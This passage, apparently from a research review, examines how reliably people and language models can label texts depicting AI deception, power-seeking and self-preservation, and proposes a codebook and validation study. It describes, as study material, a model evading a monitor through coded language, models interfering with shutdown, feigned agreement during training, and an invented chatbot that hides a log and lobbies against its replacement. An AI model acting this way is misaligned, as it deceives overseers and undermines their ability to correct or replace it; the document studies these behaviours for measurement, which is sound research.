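A high weighted kappa also doesn't guarantee reliable yes-or-no labels. The team counted a post as an incident if it scored at least 5, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. On this scale, the kappa penalty for a one-point disagreement is only about 1% of the largest possible penalty. Two coders could therefore have a high weighted kappa while putting many borderline posts on opposite sides of the cutoff.

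The rubric's score also depends on how credible the evidence is that the behaviour really occurred. A short story about a scheming computer should therefore score 0, even though it would be a clear case for a depiction label. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, records whether an AI system or a human caused the incident, and whether the cause was intentional. These two categories would carry over more easily to labelling depictions.

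### Stance and frames in text about AI

Many more studies have coded what people think of AI. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) studied Reddit posts about AI in schools. GPT-4 and one of the authors reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether a post was relevant. Agreement was much lower on frames and emotions, such as whether a post presents AI as harming learning or expresses anxiety about it. The two authors' kappa with each other averaged 0.42, while GPT-4's kappas with them were 0.61 and 0.48.

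GPT-4's averages include one easy label, whether the post refers to AI-writing detectors, which is missing from the human average. On the ten labels that all three pairs share, GPT-4's agreement with the two authors falls to 0.60 and 0.44. It still matched each author at least as well as they matched each other, but their agreement of 0.42 is a low standard. They agreed at only 0.24 on whether AI could potentially help learning.

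Stance towards AI has been easier to code. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) labels tweets as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards ChatGPT. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) sorts Reddit users' reactions to AI legal advice into ten stances. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) rates how strongly people on Chinese social media believe in fortune-telling by language models.

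| Study | What coders labelled | Agreement between people | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaba and De Cristofaro | Frames and emotions, ten labels | Kappa 0.42 | Kappa 0.60 and 0.44 |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | Stance towards ChatGPT | Alpha 0.67 | Kappa 0.78 |
| *Credible, Not Always Correct* | Stance towards AI legal advice | Kappa 0.66 | Kappa 0.74 |
| *Divination by Prompt* | Belief in AI fortune-telling, and two other dimensions | Kappa above 0.90 | Three-way kappa above 0.60 |

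The two stance studies don't quite show that models label stance better than people do. Rauchfleisch and colleagues measured human agreement on one set of 500 tweets, then compared the model with a single author on another. *Credible, Not Always Correct* scored the model against adjudicated labels, which are likely to be more reliable than either person's own. The agreement of 0.66 between people is still fairly good for ten categories. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) reports a similar alpha of 0.71 between three people who coded Reddit users' stance towards AI systems. People agreed less on finer distinctions. When the two legal researchers in *Credible, Not Always Correct* labelled the types of risk in each post, the overlap between their labels averaged only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

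In the fortune-telling study, the model clearly did worse than the two trained coders. The three-way figure includes the coders' near-perfect agreement with each other, so a value of 0.60 would mean that the model's agreement with each coder was only about 0.45. The coders also agreed with each other much more than the people in the other three studies did.

*LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) reports alphas of 0.91 to 1.00 for labels on posts about using language models for mental health. These figures deserve less weight because the researchers judged labels that the model had already assigned, which can inflate agreement.

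Researchers have also measured whether texts describe AI in human terms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a model to detect anthropomorphic language in people's descriptions of a chatbot conversation. The model had 94% precision and 92% recall against manual labels on 100 samples. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) hid the AI's name in a sentence and used a language model to calculate whether a human or a non-human pronoun was more likely in its place. This method needs no coders, but it could give the same score to a sentence saying a chatbot "decided to help" and one saying it "decided to lie".

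### Separating the topic, the tone and the claim

A document can mention AI without being about it. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found 48,201 news articles by searching for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", which also returned stories about Air India. They then had GPT-4o name each article's three central topics and kept the 8,924 articles, fewer than one in five, that had AI among them. The method made some mistakes (weighted F1 of 0.85 on 100 hand-labelled articles) but should be far more precise than the search terms alone.

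The tone of an article about AI can also be negative for reasons unrelated to how it portrays AI. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI are negative, a much higher share than in China, India or the Middle East. But the figure for North American articles on other subjects is 41%. A filter that looks for AI terms together with negative words would therefore probably flag more North American news, partly because newspapers there are also often negative about other subjects.

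The study also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash state the moral of each article and reduce it to two or three keywords. People rated 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. But the two models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped by only 0.32 to 0.40, where 1 means identical rankings. Many different morals can seem relevant to the same article, so asking people to approve a model's answer is a weak test of whether it chose the right one.

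Another problem is that essays and research papers can describe a scheming AI to argue that the danger is exaggerated. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) handles this with a separate label for whether a paper endorses a risk, contests it or merely describes it. The keyword filter makes no such distinction, so an essay arguing that AI will never deceive or kill anyone still triggers it.

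Other work offers categories without testing coders on them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines topic models of newspaper articles and tweets with 57 interviews. One debate it identifies is whether AI is a passive tool or a "digital mind". A coder who sees AI as a passive tool might be more reluctant to label a program's false statement as a lie.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) used two models to code posts by AI agents on the website Moltbook. The models' agreement with each other on strong claims about identity was low, with a kappa of only 0.37. According to the paper, both models may be too quick to find threats in such posts because AI safety is over-represented in their training data. The study has no human labels to test this.

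None of these studies codes fiction, so they offer little direct evidence about the stories in which AI characters lie or scheme.

### Deception in written transcripts

Researchers who test AI systems for deception often have a second model judge the transcripts, and some have compared its labels with people's. The material includes software development (*SWE-DeceptionBench*, 2026), dialogues in eight domains (*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, 2026), logs of a game with a hidden imposter (*Lies We Can See*, 2026), interactions over many rounds (*LH-Deception*, 2025), and individual responses (*Confidently Deceptive*, 2026).

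| Study | Items that people labelled | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-DeceptionBench* | 100 responses | 94% |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* | 60 dialogue items | Kappa 0.82 |
| *Lies We Can See* | 48 game logs | Kappa 0.71 |
| *LH-Deception* | 155 rounds from 10 interactions | Kappa 0.73 |
| *Confidently Deceptive* | Responses, without those labelled unclear | F1 0.92 for deceptive, 0.83 for non-deceptive |

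Human coders also agreed well with each other. The two coders in *Lies We Can See* reached a kappa of 0.79, somewhat above the model's 0.71. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, two researchers initially agreed on 92% of one kind of response and 90% of the other.

The score of 0.82 is the most convincing of the model results. Half of the 60 items were used to develop the judge's prompt, and people labelled the other half only after the prompt was final. The judge, GPT-5.1, scored 0.80 on the first half and 0.83 on the second, so there is no sign that the prompt was overfitted to the items used to develop it. The keyword filter was not checked this way. Despite the judge's consistent scores, people rejected 9.3% of its lie labels.

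The judge in *Confidently Deceptive* flagged 11% of the responses that people considered non-deceptive, so if 0.1% of responses were deceptive, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The labels also varied with the choice of judge, as three other models given the same rubric agreed with the study's judge at kappas of 0.39 to 0.63.

These transcripts are probably easier to label than most web documents. Every transcript concerns an AI system that might be deceiving someone, and the coder often receives the facts needed to tell whether it is. In the dialogue study, for example, people saw the relevant policy facts next to the conversation. A web document might instead be a film review that mentions a lying computer in one sentence.

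Some cases are hard to label even for specialists who can see the model's reasoning. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts in deception by language models labelled both the model's written reasoning and its response in 600 scenarios. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for the reasoning and 0.84 for the responses. But it was only 0.55 for responses about education, because the experts found it difficult to tell a strategic evasion from a teacher's simplification.

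## Predictions for deception, power-seeking and self-preservation labels

None of the tests so far asked people and models to label how novels, news and web pages depict AI systems that deceive, seek power or protect themselves, so any claim about how well they would do is a prediction. That prediction depends heavily on how the labels are defined, and published definitions differ on cases that coders will meet often.

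### Published definitions

Definitions of deception differ mainly in how much they require of the deceiver. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires the least, defining deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, add that the false beliefs must serve some outcome other than telling the truth, such as winning a game, but they don't require the system to have literal beliefs or goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, study strategic deception, in which the system must be trying to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. Park and colleagues count a chatbot that flatters its users as deceptive, but Smith and colleagues leave flattery out of scope.

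These definitions need some changes before coders can use them on documents. The word "systematic" has to be removed, because a story usually shows one lie rather than a pattern of them. The definition of deception also has to cover concealment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define strategic deception as misleading someone "with untrue information" to achieve a misaligned goal, which would leave out an AI that hides a true record.

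For power-seeking, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on a system's active efforts to gain and keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar wording and adds that the system seeks power as a means to its assigned objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines power-seeking more broadly, to include any tendency to keep options open and acquire resources, but usefully excludes cases where a person uses an AI to gain power.

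*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines self-preservation as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification, even when this conflicts with the assigned objective, and makes no claim about consciousness. Huang and colleagues describe a system that protects its own continuity to complete its objective. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) also counts it as self-preservation when an AI merely stresses how useful it is and what people would lose by turning it off, but excludes behaviour that concerns protecting a user rather than the AI itself.

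The three labels overlap. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include lying to humans about goals, making backup copies and resisting shutdown, so a single act could fit all three. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of AI agents, offers a workable way to distinguish self-preservation from power-seeking. An act is self-preservation if it aims to avoid an imminent loss, and power-seeking if it aims for control or resources beyond what short-term survival requires.

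A codebook could combine these ideas as follows, while still allowing one document to receive several labels.

| Label | The document shows an AI system trying to... | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | make someone believe something false, by a statement, an omission or concealment | Honest mistakes |
| Power-seeking | gain or keep unauthorised control, resources or access, beyond what it needs to survive | A person using an AI to gain power |
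| Self-preservation | avoid shutdown, replacement or modification | Protecting or warning a user |

### Five questions and their expected reliability

A coder who answers "does this document depict deception?" makes several judgements at once. Asking about each one separately shows where coders disagree, and each question resembles a labelling task that researchers have already tested. The table orders the questions by how reliably coders will probably answer them, starting with the most reliable.

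| Question | Resembles | A related result |
|---|---|---|
| Is an AI system acting? | Topic | Kappa 0.88 on whether articles were about mpox |
| What does it do? | Frame | Average kappa 0.63 on seven mpox frames |
| Does the text present this as fact, fiction, forecast or joke? | Irony | Macro-F1 67.5% on television sarcasm |
| Does the document approve of the behaviour? | Stance | Kappa 0.78 on stance towards ChatGPT |
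| Does the text show that the system acts knowingly, or for that end? | Implied intent | Kappa 0.71 to 0.82 on deception in transcripts |

The scores don't follow the predicted order. They come from different models, texts and metrics, so the predicted order is based mostly on what a coder must do to answer each question.

Most documents name the AI, and many state what it does, so the second question should be easier than most framing tasks. Wording still matters, because one author may write that a program "secured" extra servers and another that it "seized" them. The format usually shows whether a document is fact or fiction, and the coder has to recognise irony only when the document is a deadpan joke. Approval is harder to label, because the coder has to find the author's view of the behaviour rather than of AI in general, and a novel's characters may disagree about it.

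The last question should be the hardest because documents often don't state the purpose. The good scores on transcripts come from studies in which coders often had the facts they needed to identify a lie.

Smith and colleagues explain why it can be hard to tell whether an animal or a model means to deceive, even for someone who can experiment on it. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They raise the same doubt about a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model described the other applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit that training rewarded. A coder labelling a news report about this model could face the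 same doubt.

This order is an inference and could easily be wrong. A narrator can state what a machine wants, so in fiction purpose may be easier to label than approval. The third question may also look easier than it is, because satire is rare and a coder who misses every satirical piece could still answer correctly for nearly all documents.

### A satirical column, coded twice

Take an invented newspaper column:

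> Our council's new chatbot, Doris, has had a difficult week. On Monday she told forty pensioners that the library had moved to Belgium. On Tuesday the council announced a review of whether to replace her. By Wednesday the log of Monday's conversations had turned up in a folder called "Christmas menus 2019". Doris says she has no idea how it got there. She has also written a nine-page report which finds that she is irreplaceable. The council is satisfied, and so am I. Anyone who can lose a file that fast is ready for senior management.

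Two careful coders might answer the five questions like this:

| Question | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Is an AI system acting? | Yes | Yes |
| What does it do? | Hides a log, denies it and argues against its replacement | Misinforms users, denies knowing about a log and argues against its replacement |
| Fact, fiction, forecast or joke? | Joke | Joke about a real event |
| Does the document approve? | No, the praise is ironic | Unclear, because the joke is on the council |
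| Knowingly, or for that end? | Yes, for both the log and the report | Yes for the report, unclear for the log |
| **Deception** | Yes | No |
| **Power-seeking** | No | No |
| **Self-preservation** | Yes | Yes |

The coders differ on deception because the column never states that Doris moved the file. The first coder infers it from the timing and the folder's name. The second points out that council staff could have moved it, since they also had something to hide. The first coder's reading is better, because the last sentence works as a joke only if Doris lost the file on purpose, but the codebook doesn't rule out the second.

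The coders agree on self-preservation despite the same dispute. The first relies on both the log and the report, and the second on the report alone. If the columnist had left out the report, they would have disagreed on this label as well. This difference can be seen in their answers to the separate questions, but not in an agreement score for the label.

Different definitions would also change the labels. The library error gave forty people the same false belief, so a coder who applied the *International AI Safety Report* definition literally might label even that as deception. Carlsmith counts resisting removal as a way of keeping power, so Doris might qualify as power-seeking, but *Human Values Matter* excludes an agent that is only trying to avoid an imminent loss.

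The codebook could ask coders to record whether the text states a purpose, clearly implies it or merely allows it. For the log, the first coder would probably choose "clearly implies" and the second "merely allows". The researcher could then report results with either cutoff. The approval question should also name its target, because the columnist plainly mocks the council but has no obvious view on whether chatbots should hide logs.

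A weak model might read "so am I" literally and record approval. The best models will probably recognise the irony, because they did well on sarcastic praise in ContentBench, but recognising it doesn't show who moved the file.

### Four more hard documents

Suppose a paper asks readers to imagine a model that feigns agreement during training so that its developers won't change its goals. Purpose, normally the hardest question, is easy here because the author states it. But the scenario is neither fact nor forecast, since the author may think it unlikely, so the codebook needs a separate answer for hypotheticals. It also needs a rule for lists, because Carlsmith names more than a dozen forms of power-seeking in one sentence without describing any particular system. A sensible rule would count a passage as a depiction only if it describes a particular AI system, real or imagined, in a particular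 situation. That would exclude the list, although nobody knows whether training on a list affects a model less than training on a story.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had their first-stage model give jokes and hypothetical discussion a low rating, but a depiction label has to include both.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper treats KEEP as a self-preservation-like response, but cautions that it doesn't demonstrate a motive or intention. A coder should record that the model avoids shutdown and that the text doesn't show a purpose. If a newspaper reported the same test under the headline "AI refuses to die", the coder should record a purpose, even if the headline is misleading, because the label describes the document.

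The paper also mentions an experiment in which models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. This behaviour fits Huang and colleagues' definition of self-preservation, in which a system protects itself to complete its objective. A coder who thinks self-preservation means wanting to survive for its own sake would not apply the label.

An advertisement promising that an AI assistant "will never deceive you" shows no deception, and a capable model should handle the negation easily. But if the advertisement opens a novel in which the assistant lies to everyone, the right label depends on whether it applies to the passage or to the whole book, so the codebook has to specify which.

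**A sympathetic AI in a novel.** A nursing robot lies to soldiers to protect a child, then copies itself to another machine before they can erase it. The novel depicts deception and self-preservation, and presents both with approval. Some published definitions would still exclude the lie. Shaffer Shane and colleagues require a misaligned goal, and coders might reasonably disagree about whether saving a child is one. Definitions that refer to the designers' intentions are also hard to apply to fiction, because many novels never mention them. The codebook should leave the goal's merit out of the deception label and record it under approval.

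Role-play also complicates labelling. Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is really trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a forum post contains a real chat in which a user asks a chatbot to play a treacherous robot. Coders should answer the third question for the behaviour, not the whole document, so the answer here is "fiction" because the treachery is fictional.

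### The case for and against transfer

The best reason to expect good results is Nakamura and colleagues' finding that, for 14 political concepts, recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other under a common codebook. Some of the concepts were specialised, and several were as latent as approval or purpose.

Low agreement with people doesn't always mean that a model's labels are worse, either. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five models coded teachers' messages to an AI assistant with a 72-item codebook. Some items required coders to infer a teaching purpose that the message didn't state. Agreement, measured as the number of codes both coders assigned divided by the number at least one assigned, averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which would normally count as a failure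 for the models. But an independent expert who compared the codings without knowing their source preferred the person's in 51.5% of the cases with a preference and the model's in 48.5%.

That result is encouraging, but it rests on one expert's judgement, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. It shows only that the expert liked both codings about equally, and the expert could also answer that neither was adequate.

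Smith and colleagues' main worry is that nobody can be sure what a real model believes or wants. Fiction also avoids this problem, because a fictional computer has no beliefs beyond what the text supports. The worry still applies to news reports and chat transcripts about real systems, where the author may not know the purpose any better than the coder does.

These results may not transfer to depictions of AI, because the texts, labels and subject all differ from those in the tests. Most of the political texts were short, while a novel may contain only one relevant lie in 300 pages. The labels tested were also far more common than depictions of AI deception are likely to be, so even a model that matched careful people could produce more false positives than true cases. The subject of AI may also bias the labelling.

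Models may also misapply labels that redefine familiar words, since some models, mostly older ones, kept to a label's everyday meaning when the codebook changed it. Many people wouldn't call a kind lie "deception", so a codebook that counts kind lies as deception needs examples of them. Irony may remain difficult for people as well as models, since the coders in Bojić and colleagues' study agreed little when grading sarcasm.

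Recent evidence on specialist codebooks is also mixed. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models labelled what tutors were doing in thousands of session transcripts. With a codebook that two experts had refined over six months, the models matched the experts' labels only 57.8% of the time. The models had to choose among many categories of tutoring strategy, so this score isn't comparable with one for a yes-or-no question. It still shows that months of expert work on a codebook don't guarantee good labels from a model.

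Current models will probably match trained coders at labelling whether an AI is acting and at labelling acts that the text states. They also have a good chance of matching coders on whether the author approves, when the author argues openly. The evidence on purposes that the text only implies is too limited to rely on a model without testing it first.

### A validation study

The test should begin with the codebook. He, Zhou and colleagues had six models apply an early version to 6,595 utterances, then asked experts about the ones on which the models disagreed most. They measured disagreement on each utterance $u$ by

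$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose label $c$. It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 1, when every model chooses a different label. If six models split evenly between "fiction" and "joke", the score is 0.39, and if five choose "fiction" and one chooses "joke", it is 0.25.

In the most successful method, experts labelled the disputed cases and explained their reasons, and a model then rewrote the codebook using these explanations. This raised accuracy to 64.9%. When experts instead answered general questions about the rules, accuracy reached at most 60.5%. Two automatic methods that used no expert labels did worse than the original codebook. For depiction labels, it would therefore make sense to have experts label documents like the Doris column and explain their answers, instead of asking them for a general theory of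 deception.

Once the codebook is final, the researcher should fix the model versions and prompts and draw a new sample. Error rates probably differ between news, fiction, technical writing, online discussion and advertising, so each genre should be sampled separately. Within each genre, the researcher should sample at random from three groups: documents that all the models flag, documents on which they disagree, and documents that none of them flags. The researcher should also record each document's chance of selection, so that the results can be weighted to represent the whole corpus.

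The third group contains the missed cases, and checking it takes much less reading if the models answer the first question well. Suppose 20,000 documents out of a million show an AI system acting, and the models flag 3,000 of them. If people read 1,000 of the remaining 17,000 and find no missed cases, there are probably at most about 50 in that group. If they had drawn the 1,000 from all 997,000 unflagged documents and found none, there could still be up to about 3,000. The lower figure is useful only if the models rarely fail to notice an AI, so people should also check some of the discarded documents, especially fiction.

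Two trained people should then code every sampled document independently, without seeing the models' answers. They should answer all five questions and mark the sentences they relied on. An expert should decide where the two disagree, or where they agree with each other but not with the models. A researcher who studies AI deception would suit the safety papers, and a literary scholar might be better for the novels.

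Liu and colleagues' procedure would work well here. The expert sees two answers in random order, without knowing which came from a person, and can prefer one, accept both or reject both. Accepting both is evidence that the codebook allows two readings. The expert should also review a random sample of documents on which everyone agreed. For several codes in that study, the expert rejected a reading that the human coders shared and preferred the model's.

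The results should include separate error rates for each question and genre. Suppose that on true cases of deception, a model identifies the actor correctly 98% of the time, the act 95% of the time and the purpose 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right 74% of the time. Reporting only that 74% recall would hide the fact that most of the errors are about purpose. Separate error rates would also test the predicted order, which would be wrong if, for example, coders made fewer errors about purpose than about approval in most genres.

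The number of documents depends on the precision the researcher expects and the margin of error they will accept. For an expected precision of $p$ and a 95% margin of $d$, a simple random sample of flagged documents needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

Estimating a precision near 80% to within five percentage points takes about 246 flagged documents. If precision were nearer 50%, it would take 385. These figures assume that the final human labels are correct and that the documents are unrelated, so 246 chapters from ten novels would give a much less precise estimate.

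Getting the same accuracy for each of the five genres would take 1,230 flagged documents, or 2,460 readings with two coders. At ten minutes each, that is 410 hours for one label, not counting time spent on unflagged documents. A team with less money could test fewer genres or accept a wider margin. It could also start with deception, which has the most existing research to compare with.

Even accurate labels may not identify the documents that change a model's behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models to read samples of fine-tuning data and predict whether training on it would make another model more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were right 49% and 51% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%. A system that combined a model's ratings of the data with other information,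 such as how often each failure had occurred in earlier training runs, reached 70%. The data were mostly an assistant's answers to users, so the results may not apply to stories and news.
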